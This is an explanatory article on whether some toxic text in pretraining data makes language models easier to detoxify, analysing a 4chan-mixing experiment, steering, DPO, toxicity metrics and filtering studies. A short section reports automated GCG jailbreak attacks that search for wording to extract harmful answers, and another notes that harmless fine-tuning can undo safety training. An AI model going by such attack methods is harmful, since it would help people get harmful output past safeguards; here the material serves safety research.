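# The Inverted-U Effect of Harmful and Low-Quality Text in Pretraining Data

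## What does it mean for harmful training text to have an inverted-U effect?

The inverted-U effect is a proposed relationship between the amount of harmful text in a language model's training data and how easily developers can later make the model safe. Under this proposal, a model whose training data include some toxic text responds better to safety measures than a model trained on none, but the advantage shrinks once the toxic share grows too large. A graph of the benefit against the toxic share therefore rises, peaks and falls, like an upside-down U. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed the effect in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, after training a series of small models on filtered web pages mixed with posts from the forum 4chan. The idea conflicts with the usual practice of removing such text before training.

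### From web text to assistant

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), given the tokens before it. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) until the network gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. Post-training covers all the later steps that shape a model's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a base model made by Meta. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continued with George W. Bush's name, then went on to senators, executive orders and the calendar for 2009. A model of the same size that had also gone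 through post-training named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

Developers choose what text goes into pretraining and in what proportions, which together make up the pretraining mixture. Few companies publish theirs, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full list for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Of 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% came from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.89% from computer code, with mathematics pages, scientific papers and encyclopedias making up the rest. The developers changed the proportions from those of the text they had collected. They repeated their 137 billion tokens of code about three times to reach 409 billion, but used little more than half as many web tokens as they had collected.

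Web pages used for pretraining contain harmful text, and models reproduce it. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) had the early model GPT-2 finish thousands of innocuous half-sentences 25 times each. For 48% of these half-sentences, at least one of the 25 endings was toxic. They then continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 more documents. The figure fell to 23% when the documents were non-toxic and rose to 77% when they were toxic. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) similarly reports that stricter toxicity filtering of C4, a large corpus of cleaned web text, tended to produce less toxic models.

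*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) sorts the usual filtering methods into blocklists of web addresses, lists of forbidden words, and automatic classifiers that score each document. Ettinger and colleagues, for instance, used an address blocklist to exclude spam and adult sites. A newer approach, described in *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), uses a language model to rewrite toxic passages instead of deleting them. All filters remove some harmless text. Blocking pornographic sites, for example, also reduces the amount of text by and about LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English. Filters also miss some harmful text, so a corpus described as "clean" in this literature still contains a little of it.

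### The claim, stated exactly

Let p be the fraction of all pretraining tokens that are undesirable. With 90 billion clean tokens and 10 billion toxic ones, p = 0.10. Dividing by the clean tokens alone would give 0.11, so figures from studies that define the share differently must be converted first. Let C(p) be the controllability of a model pretrained at share p, meaning how much a given intervention reduces the model's unwanted output and how much general ability the model loses as a result.

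The inverted-U claim is that C(p) peaks at some share p strictly between 0 and the largest share tested, so it is higher there than at either endpoint.

An inverted U is easy to confuse with two similar claims. The weaker claim is that removing all harmful text hurts, so that C(p) is greater than C(0) for at least one p above zero. Every inverted U implies this, but the reverse does not follow, because C(p) may not fall at higher shares. The other claim is that more harmful text helps steadily, so that C(p) rises across the whole range and is highest at m. This contradicts an inverted U over the same range, although the rise may be the left-hand slope of a curve that peaks further out. For a developer assembling a training corpus, evidence that complete removal hurts is a reason to loosen a filter somewhat, but only an inverted U implies that there is an amount to aim for and that the developer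 can overshoot it.

Showing a peak takes at least three shares of harmful text, since one in between has to score higher than both ends. But three points are weak evidence, because training runs on identical data vary with the random numbers used to start them. If the share had no effect and the models differed only by this noise, the middle of three would still score best one time in three. With six shares, one of the four inner ones would score best two times in three. A peak therefore counts as evidence only if it is higher than both ends of the curve by more than repeated runs at a single share differ from one another.

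Few studies meet that standard because doing so is expensive. Every point on the curve requires pretraining a model from scratch, and pretraining took more than 90% of the computing used to build Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that one pass through the whole process cost about $2.75 million for the Olmo 3 model with 32 billion weights. Researchers who want a curve with several points, and repeats at each, have to use much smaller models.

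### Three outcomes that can part company

The share of harmful text in pretraining data affects at least three outcomes, so there is no single answer to whether such text makes a model worse. The outcomes are how toxic the base model's output is, how well the model can tell toxic text from harmless text (recognition), and how toxic the output remains after developers intervene, which bears on controllability.

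The first two tend to rise and fall together, although one is unwelcome and the other useful. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that toxicity filtering made a model generate less toxic text but also made it worse at identifying toxic text. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, base toxicity and recognition both increased with the share of 4chan data, while toxicity after steering fell until the share reached about 10% and then rose.

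A model can get better at recognising toxicity, produce more of it, and still end up less toxic after treatment, partly because a network can carry information that does not govern its output. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write that developers want this separation, so that a model can represent a misconception held by half of all people without asserting it in half of its answers. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) measured such a gap for truthfulness. They trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, on the internal activations of LLaMA 7B as it processed true and false answers. The probes were 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own generated answers. An intervention can try to close this kind of gap, and a clearer internal representation gives it more information to use.

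The size of the drop in toxicity can also be a misleading measure of controllability. If an intervention lowers one model's toxicity score from 30 to 15 and another's from 50 to 20, the second model has the larger drop but is still more toxic. Because base toxicity tends to rise with p, looking only at the drop makes models trained on a lot of harmful text seem better than they are. It is safer to compare the toxicity that remains after the intervention. On a graph of remaining toxicity, where lower is better, the inverted U becomes a U, with its best point at the bottom.

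### Four ways to intervene

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) divides detoxification methods into those that update a model's weights, those that control its choice of words during generation, and those that steer its internal activations. The studies of the inverted U use weight updates, activation steering, and plain instructions.

Prompting puts an instruction before the user's text. Li, Chen and colleagues used one that begins, "Ensure all outputs are respectful, unbiased, and free from toxic content." Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the result depends on how well the model already follows instructions, and base models follow them poorly.

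Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers. The model is still trained to predict the next token, and it comes to imitate the examples.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Earlier methods trained a separate model to score answers and then applied reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a single classification-style objective could replace both steps. DPO usually follows supervised fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, used 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and then 150,000 preference pairs.

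Steering changes a model's activations as it generates text, without changing its weights. In inference-time intervention (ITI), a version by Li, Patel and colleagues, researchers train a probe on each attention head, a small unit that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and select the heads with the most accurate probes. At every token, they shift the output x of each selected head to x + ασθ, where θ is the direction that separates the two kinds of text, σ is the spread of activations along that direction, and α is a strength the user sets. ITI was first developed to reduce false answers, and it raised one fine-tuned model's rate of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. Setting α too high makes the model less helpful.

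These methods work differently enough that C(p) depends on both the model and the intervention, so a peak under steering doesn't guarantee a peak under DPO.

### How researchers measure the outcomes

Most toxicity figures in this literature come from Perspective API, a free classifier run by Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one so rude or unreasonable that other people would probably leave the conversation. Perspective scores run from 0 to 1, though some papers multiply them by 100. Gehman and colleagues treat the score as a probability and label a text toxic if it scores at least 0.5. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* points out that the score measures the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. A fall from 40 to 20 therefore doesn't mean that the output is half as offensive.

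The classifier has well-documented faults. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study it. They report that it flags African American English and harmless mentions of gay people too readily, and misses hatred that contains no abusive words. Jigsaw also retrained it without notice. When other researchers rescored the same set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by a net 49%. Perspective scores are therefore best compared within a single study, where one version graded every model. Jigsaw's engineering manager told Tech Brew, in *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used the tool both to grade model output and to cut harmful training data. Using one classifier for both jobs is circular, because it will miss the same kinds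 of text in the output that it missed in the corpus. Old results will soon be even harder to check, since Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

Two datasets supply the prompts for generating the text that Perspective scores. RealToxicityPrompts contains 100,000 sentence openings from web text, about 22,000 of them toxic. Gehman and colleagues, who created it, report the highest score among 25 continuations per prompt, averaged over prompts, and the chance that at least one of the 25 is toxic. Both measures reflect a model's most toxic continuations, so they are higher than a plain average over the same continuations would be.

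*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) contains 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half benign, all written by the language model GPT-3. About 98% contain no slurs or swearing. Researchers ask models whether the statements are toxic and compare the answers with human ratings. They also use the statements as prompts and score what the models write. Perspective is an unreliable scorer for this second use, because Hartvigsen and colleagues show examples of veiled insults that it rates as harmless. A low Perspective score could therefore mean that a model has stopped producing hateful text or only that it has stopped swearing.

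To check whether an intervention has harmed a model's general performance, researchers measure how well the model still predicts ordinary text. The standard measure is cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token in a sample of web text, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a rise of 0.1 means that the model gives the correct token about 10% less probability than before, on a geometric average. Loss on web text is a rough guide to general ability, and some studies add exam-style tests of knowledge and reasoning.

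Finally, attack success rate is the fraction of harmful requests that a model complies with, often after an automated search for wording that gets past its safeguards. It measures a different failure from toxicity, since a model can politely explain how to build a weapon, and Perspective would give that explanation a low toxicity score.

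## What did the central experiment find, and how firm is its curve?

The direct evidence for an inverted U comes from twelve small language models. Li, Chen and colleagues trained them on cleaned web pages mixed with 4chan posts, at shares of 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, and then tried several ways of making them less toxic. After treatment, models trained on 10% toxic data were less toxic than models trained on none, often by a wide margin. The evidence that larger shares undo part of this benefit is much weaker. Under supervised fine-tuning, the loss is less than one point on a 100-point scale.

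### The twelve models

Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 web text constant and added 4chan text to it, so no model could do worse merely because it had seen less clean text. The total grew from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion as the share of 4chan text rose. They trained two models at each share, with different random seeds, and each run took up to 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. They included a 25% share, which they consider far too high for practical use, to make sure that the turning point fell inside the range.

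The size of these models is uncertain. Li and colleagues call them Olmo-1B, after an open model with roughly a billion weights, and describe a network with 24 layers and a hidden size of 1,024 (the number of values that represent each token). But the official model has 16 layers and a hidden size of 2,048, according to Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) in *OLMo*. A smaller version in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), with 16 layers and a hidden size of 1,024, has 371 million weights, and extending it to 24 layers gives about 506 million. Either the printed description is wrong or the models were about half as large as their name suggests. In both cases, they were trained on about a hundredth as many tokens as the 2 trillion that Groeneveld and colleagues used for the official model.

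Li and colleagues treat 4chan as almost completely toxic, but only 37% of the posts in their source archive scored above 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective, an automated classifier. Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) reported that result in *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, for which they collected the archive's 134.5 million posts from the forum's "Politically Incorrect" board between 2016 and 2019. If toxic posts are about as long as the others, roughly 4% of the text in a mixture with 10% 4chan text would score above 0.5. The true share of toxic text is probably higher, because Perspective misses hatred that contains no abusive words. A developer can't use the 10% figure as a target for a toxicity filter, because it measures how much of the text came from one forum.

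### What happened when they intervened

For steering, Li and colleagues used inference-time intervention on 30 attention heads, at strengths of 4 (weak), 8 (mid) and 12 (strong). They had each model continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the continuations from 0 to 100 with Perspective. They also measured cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text to see how much each treatment degraded general language modeling. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text, and lower is better in every column.

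| Treatment | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% toxic: ToxiGen | 10% toxic: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% toxic: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Mid steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
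| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without any treatment, the model trained on toxic text is more toxic than the clean model, by 8 points on ToxiGen and 15 on RealToxicityPrompts. But it is less toxic than the clean model when both are given the same treatment, and this holds for every treatment in the table.

The contrast between the two models is most striking under weak steering, which raised the loss of both by 0.03. The ToxiGen score fell by 33 points for the model trained on toxic text and by 5 for the clean model. On RealToxicityPrompts, the scores fell by 26 and 6 points respectively. The model trained on toxic text also ended with lower toxicity scores, 16.25 against 36.30 on ToxiGen and 20.09 against 24.83 on RealToxicityPrompts.

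Instructing the models to be respectful reduced toxicity much more in the model trained on 10% toxic text than in the clean model. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 10% model's score fell from 46.08 to 24.84, while the clean model's score went from 31.15 to 31.00. Both models had a loss of 2.62 with the instruction. The 10% model had the same loss without it, so it didn't become less toxic by getting worse at prediction. Li and colleagues report prompting results for only these two shares of toxic text, so the comparison bears on whether some toxic text is better than none but can't show whether there is a peak.

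The researchers also tried two methods that label the training text instead of adding to it. MEDA attaches a Perspective score to each piece of text, and INST attaches a sentence stating whether the text is toxic. At test time, they include the non-toxic label in the prompt to elicit non-toxic text. INST lowered ToxiGen toxicity to 18.99 with a loss of 2.73, which is close to the weakly steered 10% model, but its toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was still 30.09. MEDA scored 22.02 on ToxiGen and 28.32 on RealToxicityPrompts, with a loss of 2.71.

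Li and colleagues' table doesn't quite support their conclusion that the 10% model with weak steering beats all the baselines on toxicity and keeps the lowest loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, the clean model with strong steering scores 13.33, well below the 20.09 of the 10% model with weak steering. The clean model also has a lower loss than that model's 2.65 with either prompting or weak steering.

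### Comparing models at equal cost

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength becomes unfair as the strength increases. The formula by Li, Patel and colleagues scales each push by the spread of the model's own activations, so if 4chan text widens that spread, a setting of 12 pushes the 4chan-trained model further than the clean one. The losses are consistent with this explanation, since strong steering raised the clean model's loss by 0.28 and the 4chan-trained model's by 0.61. This means that the probability of the correct next token, taken as a geometric average, fell by about 24% in the clean model and 46% in the 4chan-trained one. The lowest toxicity score in the table, 2.63, therefore belongs to a model that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

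It is fairer to compare the toxicity that remains at a given loss, or the loss at a given toxicity. *GAPS* (2026), a study of more selective steering, compares methods at matched toxicity and reports their perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. The published scores from the 4chan experiment allow a similar comparison. In the next table, values marked ≈ are linear interpolations between the two nearest steering strengths.

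| Loss after steering | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | ≈34.5 | 16.25 | ≈23.8 | 20.09 |
| 2.72 | 28.31 | ≈13.4 | 20.41 | ≈18.1 |
| 2.85 | ≈21.4 | 8.19 | ≈14.7 | 14.28 |
| 2.88 | 19.82 | ≈7.8 | 13.33 | ≈13.7 |

On ToxiGen, training on toxic text helps at every level of loss. The gap is visible without interpolation, because the 10% model with weak steering (16.25 at a loss of 2.65) beats the clean model with strong steering (19.82 at 2.88) on both measures. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage is about 4 points under light steering and shrinks to almost nothing as the steering gets heavier. Under strong steering, the published scores are 14.28 at a loss of 2.85 for the 10% model and 13.33 at 2.88 for the clean model. A developer who wanted strong detoxification on text like that in RealToxicityPrompts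 would have gained nothing from adding 4chan data.

RealToxicityPrompts deserves more weight than ToxiGen here for two reasons. Li and colleagues picked the 10% model because it had the lowest steered toxicity on ToxiGen, and a model picked for its score on a test tends to look slightly better on that test than it really is. They also trained their probes on ToxiGen statements. If those probes set the steering directions, as they do in the standard method, the steering was fitted to the same kind of text later used to test it. Neither problem comes close to explaining the 18-point gap, but the size of the ToxiGen result probably reflects ToxiGen itself more than toxicity in general.

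Li and colleagues wrote in a summary for general readers that models trained with some toxic data maintain "their abilities while being safer". That fairly describes the 10% model under prompting or weak steering, but under strong steering the model is safer and noticeably less able.

### Fine-tuning and preference training

Steering is used more in research than in industry. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark, AxBench, on which steering vectors did poorly compared with simple prompting and fine-tuning. The results for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore matter more to most developers. They are also the only results that Li and colleagues tabulate for each share, since some of the steered scores appear only in a chart.

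Neither stage specifically targeted toxicity. The fine-tuning data were general instruction collections, including one for code, and the preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a set of model answers graded by AI. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Share of 4chan text | Fine-tuning: ToxiGen | Fine-tuning: RealToxicityPrompts | Fine-tuning: loss | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: loss |
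|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 2.69 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 2.73 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 2.75 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

DPO barely reduced the clean model's toxicity, which went from 41.40 to 38.86 on ToxiGen and from 31.15 to 29.67 on RealToxicityPrompts. With 10% toxic text in pretraining, the same procedure lowered the RealToxicityPrompts score from 46.08 to 13.02. This is probably the paper's best evidence that removing all toxic text can backfire, because developers use DPO in practice and the result hardly depends on how one weighs toxicity against loss. After DPO, the 5% model is less toxic than the clean one on both datasets and has a slightly lower loss, 2.70 against 2.71.

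The fine-tuning results show an effect in the same direction, but a much weaker one. The best and worst of the five scores differ by 1.82 points on ToxiGen and 2.22 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the loss rises at every step, from 2.68 to 2.75. A developer who relied on fine-tuning alone would reduce toxicity slightly but also make the model slightly worse.

### Is there really a peak?

If controllability peaks, toxicity scores should fall and then rise as the share of toxic data grows. In the chart of steered models on ToxiGen, toxicity falls until the share reaches 10% and then rises, though it stays below the clean model's level. The DPO and fine-tuning scores follow a similar pattern and are lowest at 15% on ToxiGen and 10% on RealToxicityPrompts.

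Fitting a parabola through the three lowest neighbouring scores gives a rough estimate of where the minimum lies between the tested shares. For both DPO and fine-tuning, this puts the minimum at 13.4% on ToxiGen and 12.2% on RealToxicityPrompts. These results shouldn't be counted as four separate confirmations, because all four curves start from the same base models. If the models at 20% had happened to come out a little worse than usual, for reasons unrelated to 4chan, all four curves would turn up at the same place.

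The curve is also very flat near its lowest point. Moving from 10% to 15% changes the DPO scores by 0.57 and 0.17 points and the fine-tuning scores by even less. These differences are too small to separate 10% from 15%, so 10% is best understood as the tested share at which the steered curve happened to be lowest. Li and colleagues call 10% a sweet spot for the small model and small amount of data they used, and advise developers to find their own figure by experiment.

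The curve's later rise is much less certain than its initial fall. Under DPO, the score rises between its lowest point and 20% by 2.46 points on ToxiGen and 2.95 on RealToxicityPrompts. Whether that is a lot depends on how much two models trained on the same mixture differ by chance. Li and colleagues trained two models at every share but don't report the spread of these scores. If each reported score is the average of the two models, and *s* is the standard deviation between models at the same share, then the difference between two shares has a standard error of *s*. The rise therefore exceeds two standard errors only if *s* is below about 1.2 points on ToxiGen and 1.5 on RealToxicityPrompts. The fall is 12 points on ToxiGen and 17 on RealToxicityPrompts, so it would exceed two standard errors even if *s* were as large as 6 and 8 points respectively.

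The choice of prompts also adds noise, but averaging over 3,000 scores between 0 and 100 limits it. For the DPO scores on ToxiGen, the standard error of a difference between two shares is at most about 1.2 points, so chance in the prompts alone is unlikely to have produced the rise under DPO. It could, however, have produced the fine-tuned models' rises of 0.75 and 0.61 points.

Li and colleagues trained models at 25% to be sure of catching the turn, but their table of DPO and fine-tuning results stops at 20%. The rise at the right of each DPO curve therefore rests on one clearly higher point. If toxicity after DPO actually levels off at 10% and stays flat, chance would still put the lowest score at 10% or 15%, rather than 20%, two times in three. A score at 25% well above the one at 20% would have made a plateau much harder to defend.

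The scores strongly support the claim that some toxic text beats none under DPO and light steering, at least for models like these. They moderately support a downturn under DPO and give almost no support for one under fine-tuning. For steering, the chart shows a downturn with error bars of one standard deviation, but only on ToxiGen. It also compares models at equal steering strength, though comparing them at equal loss would be more informative.

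### General ability

Li and colleagues also tested whether the 4chan text made the models less capable. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and eight other standard benchmarks, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. For the MMLU scores below, they compared models after each had seen the same total number of tokens.

| Share of 4chan text | MMLU accuracy (%) | BoolQ accuracy (%) | Mean of the eight benchmarks (%) |
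|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.2 | 58 | 52 |
| 5% | 31.5 | 56 | 52 |
| 10% | 32.1 | 50 | 51 |
| 15% | 32.4 | 54 | 51 |
| 20% | 32.8 | 57 | 52 |
| 25% | 31.4 | 55 | 51 |

The MMLU scores rise gently up to 20% toxic data and then drop back almost to where they began, so they also form a small inverted U. In the body of the paper, Li and colleagues suggest that a moderate amount of toxic data can improve general ability, perhaps by adding linguistic variety. In the appendix they say more cautiously that accuracy "fluctuates only slightly", which fits the numbers better. The scores span 1.6 points on an exam where guessing gets 25%, and the average of the other benchmarks moves by no more than a point.

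The BoolQ scores show how a smooth curve can mislead. They dip by 8 points, with the lowest score at 10% 4chan text. Nobody has proposed that 10% is the worst possible share for answering yes-or-no questions, and the obvious explanation is that models this small are close to guessing. Noisy scores can easily form a smooth curve across five or six points. The fall in toxicity under DPO deserves more confidence because it is deeper and appears on two datasets, but the upturn that follows it is only about a third as large as the BoolQ dip.

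The benchmarks show that performance did not collapse when 4chan text made up a fifth or a quarter of the training data. But a model that scores 31% on MMLU has little knowledge to lose, and Li and colleagues ran these tests on the base models, before any of the treatments that raised the loss.

### Resistance to jailbreaks

Li and colleagues also tested whether toxic pretraining data would make a model harder to attack. They took 200 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and ran GCG, an automated attack that uses a model's internals to search for wording that gets a harmful answer. They attacked the clean model and the 10% model, each with no steering and with strong steering.

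Without steering, attacks succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% of the time against the model trained on toxic data. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%. Li and colleagues take the second model's lower rate under steering as a sign that toxic pretraining data can make a model more resistant to attack.

The difference is 92 successful attacks against 77. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, the gap of 7.5 percentage points is about 1.5 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from about 2 points in favour of the clean model to 17 points in favour of the 10% model. A difference that size could easily be luck. If both models faced the same 200 requests, comparing them request by request might be more decisive, but the paper gives only the totals.

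Even a larger gap would be hard to interpret, because under strong steering the 10% model's loss reached 3.23, against 2.88 for the clean model. A model that has become worse at producing text in general may also fail to give a usable answer to a harmful request, and nobody would want to stop attacks by damaging the model in this way. Weak steering would have been a better setting for this test, since it raised both models' loss by the same amount. The jailbreak results can't show a peak either, because they cover only two shares.

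### Was it the toxicity?

Li and colleagues added 4chan text without removing anything, so the models with larger shares of it also trained for longer. The models at 25% saw 28% more tokens than the clean models. Some of the improvement could therefore come from extra training of any kind, and a clean model trained on a matching amount of additional C4 would have settled the question. There is some evidence against this explanation, because more training normally lowers the loss on web text, yet the 10% model started with a slightly higher loss than the clean one. Extra training also can't easily explain the upturn, since the models past the turning point trained the longest.

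The reported total of 25.7 billion tokens, 20.1 billion of them clean, doesn't match a 25% share of 4chan text. The total would be 26.8 billion if 4chan text made up 25% of all tokens, or 25.1 billion if it equaled 25% of the clean tokens. The reported figures imply a share of about 22% by the first definition and 28% by the second. This doesn't affect the shape of the curve, but it does affect the exact position of each point along it. For example, if Li and colleagues measured 4chan text against clean text only, a 10% model could have a true share of all tokens closer to 9%.

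A more serious problem is that 4chan differs from ordinary web pages in much more than toxicity. Papasavva and colleagues describe mostly anonymous posts, in threads averaging about 40 posts, with distinctive slang and frequent discussion of politics and race. One post in eight mentions a national, religious or political group. Training on 4chan therefore exposes a model to more text about minority groups, which are ToxiGen's subject, as well as to more hostility. The model might respond better to detoxification because it has seen more toxic text, or because it has seen more informal argument about the groups that ToxiGen covers.

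The 10% model seems to have benefited from more than learning to tell C4 and 4chan apart. If it had learned only that distinction, an intervention against toxicity could push it back towards writing like C4. It should then be about as toxic as a model trained only on C4, which scored 41.40 on ToxiGen and 31.15 on RealToxicityPrompts. The 10% model scored well below both figures with prompting, with weak steering and with DPO, although steering can push a model past the point where it resembles ordinary C4 text.

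Researchers could separate the effect of toxicity from that of style by training on 4chan text with the toxicity removed. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) sampled a post and a reply from each of 100,000 threads in the same archive and had Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 rewrite them to remove toxic content while keeping any useful information. This sample is about 0.15% of the archive, far too little for a pretraining experiment, and the rewriting probably removes some slang along with the insults. Papasavva and colleagues published a Perspective toxicity score with every post that contains text, so it would be easier to add only the low-scoring posts and see whether the benefit remains. Those posts would keep the board's slang, subjects and format, but also any hatred that Perspective missed.

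Li and colleagues offer evidence that toxicity is what matters, from probes of the models' internal activations and from a toy model, and they propose an explanation based on how clearly a network represents a concept. But that evidence compares models trained with and without 4chan text, so the same difference in style and subject could also account for the results.

### What other researchers have made of it

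The experiment appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. As of early December 2026, no replication seems to have been published, nor any public review or further reply from the authors. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), for instance, cites the work, while Castillo and colleagues review several ways of building safety into pretraining without discussing it. Pretraining for an exact repeat would take no more than about 2,300 GPU-hours, which is little by the standards of the field. For now, any estimate of how far chance could move these scores has to come from the same twelve models that produced the curve.

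## Does removing harmful text make a model harder to make safe?

Li, Chen and colleagues started with clean text and added posts from 4chan, whereas developers usually start with web text that already contains harmful material and filter it out. If the left side of the inverted U applies to ordinary filtering, a model trained on very strictly filtered text should respond worse to safety training than one trained on text with some harmful material left in. Studies show that filtering makes models worse at recognising toxic text. The evidence that filtering also makes them harder to make safe is weaker, and for ordinary web text it rests mainly on one difference of five percentage points.

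### What stricter filters cost

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* compares models with 1.5 billion weights, pretrained on differently filtered versions of C4 and of the Pile, a corpus drawn from 22 sources such as books, code and medical papers. The researchers scored each document with Perspective and removed everything above a threshold. A threshold of 0.95 removes only documents that the classifier is almost sure are toxic, while 0.3 also removes many doubtful cases. They fine-tuned the models on a broad set of question-answering tasks. The table gives the results for C4 as changes from the model trained on unfiltered text.

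| Filter applied to C4 | Data kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 0.0 |
| Remove above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Remove above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Remove above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Remove above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Remove above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |

Heavier filtering made models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognizing it. On every dataset, the models best at recognizing toxicity were trained with the inverse filter (the table's first row), which removed the documents with the lowest toxicity scores. Stricter filters also made models worse at answering questions unrelated to toxicity.

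Having less training text may explain some of these losses, but not all of them. The strictest filter discarded 39% of the corpus, and models trained on less text usually learn less. But removing the least toxic 8% of C4 raised the average score by 1.7 points, while removing the most toxic 5% lowered it by 0.7. When a quality filter removed more than half of C4, the average still rose slightly.

The researchers also removed one source at a time from the Pile, and the effect depended more on which source they removed than on how much text it contained. Removing books, 7% of the corpus, lowered the question-answering score by 2.7 points and the toxicity recognition score by 1.3. Removing code and mathematics, 19% of the corpus, lowered the question-answering score by only 0.1. Removing academic papers, another 13%, had no effect on toxicity recognition.

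Books help explain why a toxicity filter might hurt a model's general knowledge. They contain more profanity and sexual content than the rest of the Pile, but they also score highly for text quality. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores are about two and a half times as long as the average document. A filter that removes such documents discards a lot of long, well-written prose along with the abuse, and losing that prose may explain the drop in question answering. The researchers didn't put these models through safety training, so the study provides evidence about how well they recognize toxicity, but only indirect evidence about how easily they can be controlled.

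### A control for the lost text

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, tested whether a filter's side effects come from losing toxic text or from losing text of any kind. BabyLMs are small models trained on about 100 million words, roughly as much language as a 13-year-old has encountered, and the version used here takes about 30 GPU-hours to pretrain. Classifiers marked 3.39% of the sentences in the corpus as toxic or hateful. The researchers trained one model with all of those sentences deleted and another with the same number of harmless sentences deleted instead.

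Both deletions slightly lowered the models' scores on grammar and basic world knowledge, and by about the same amount, so the loss of ability in these models came from having less text. Deleting the toxic sentences also clearly reduced stereotyping, which the researchers measured by how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. Deleting harmless sentences didn't reduce it nearly as much, so the models' fall in bias came from removing toxicity.

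This seems to conflict with the results for the Pile, where the kind of text mattered more than the amount. The difference in scale probably explains part of the conflict. When a model sees only 100 million words, losing any 3% of them hurts performance. Learning grammar also depends less on particular sources than answering factual questions does.

Trhlik and colleagues also had a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences instead of deleting them. The trained model's ability rose slightly, but its bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting model added its own biases. They measured all of this before any safety training. A model that is less biased at that stage could still do worse after safety training, just as models pretrained on 4chan text were more toxic at first but easier to detoxify.

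### Training on only the safest text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, followed their models through safety training. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. Two classifiers each rated every web page for harm from 0 (safe) to 5, and the researchers used the higher score. After pretraining, they instruction-tuned the models, using about a tenth of the examples to teach them to refuse harmful requests.

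The researchers then fine-tuned each model once more, this time on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can undo earlier safety training. Finally, they measured attack success rate.

| Pretraining text | Attack success after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| … plus rewritten versions of pages scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
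| … plus refusals based on pages scoring 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| … plus moral education | 23.0% or 20.0% |
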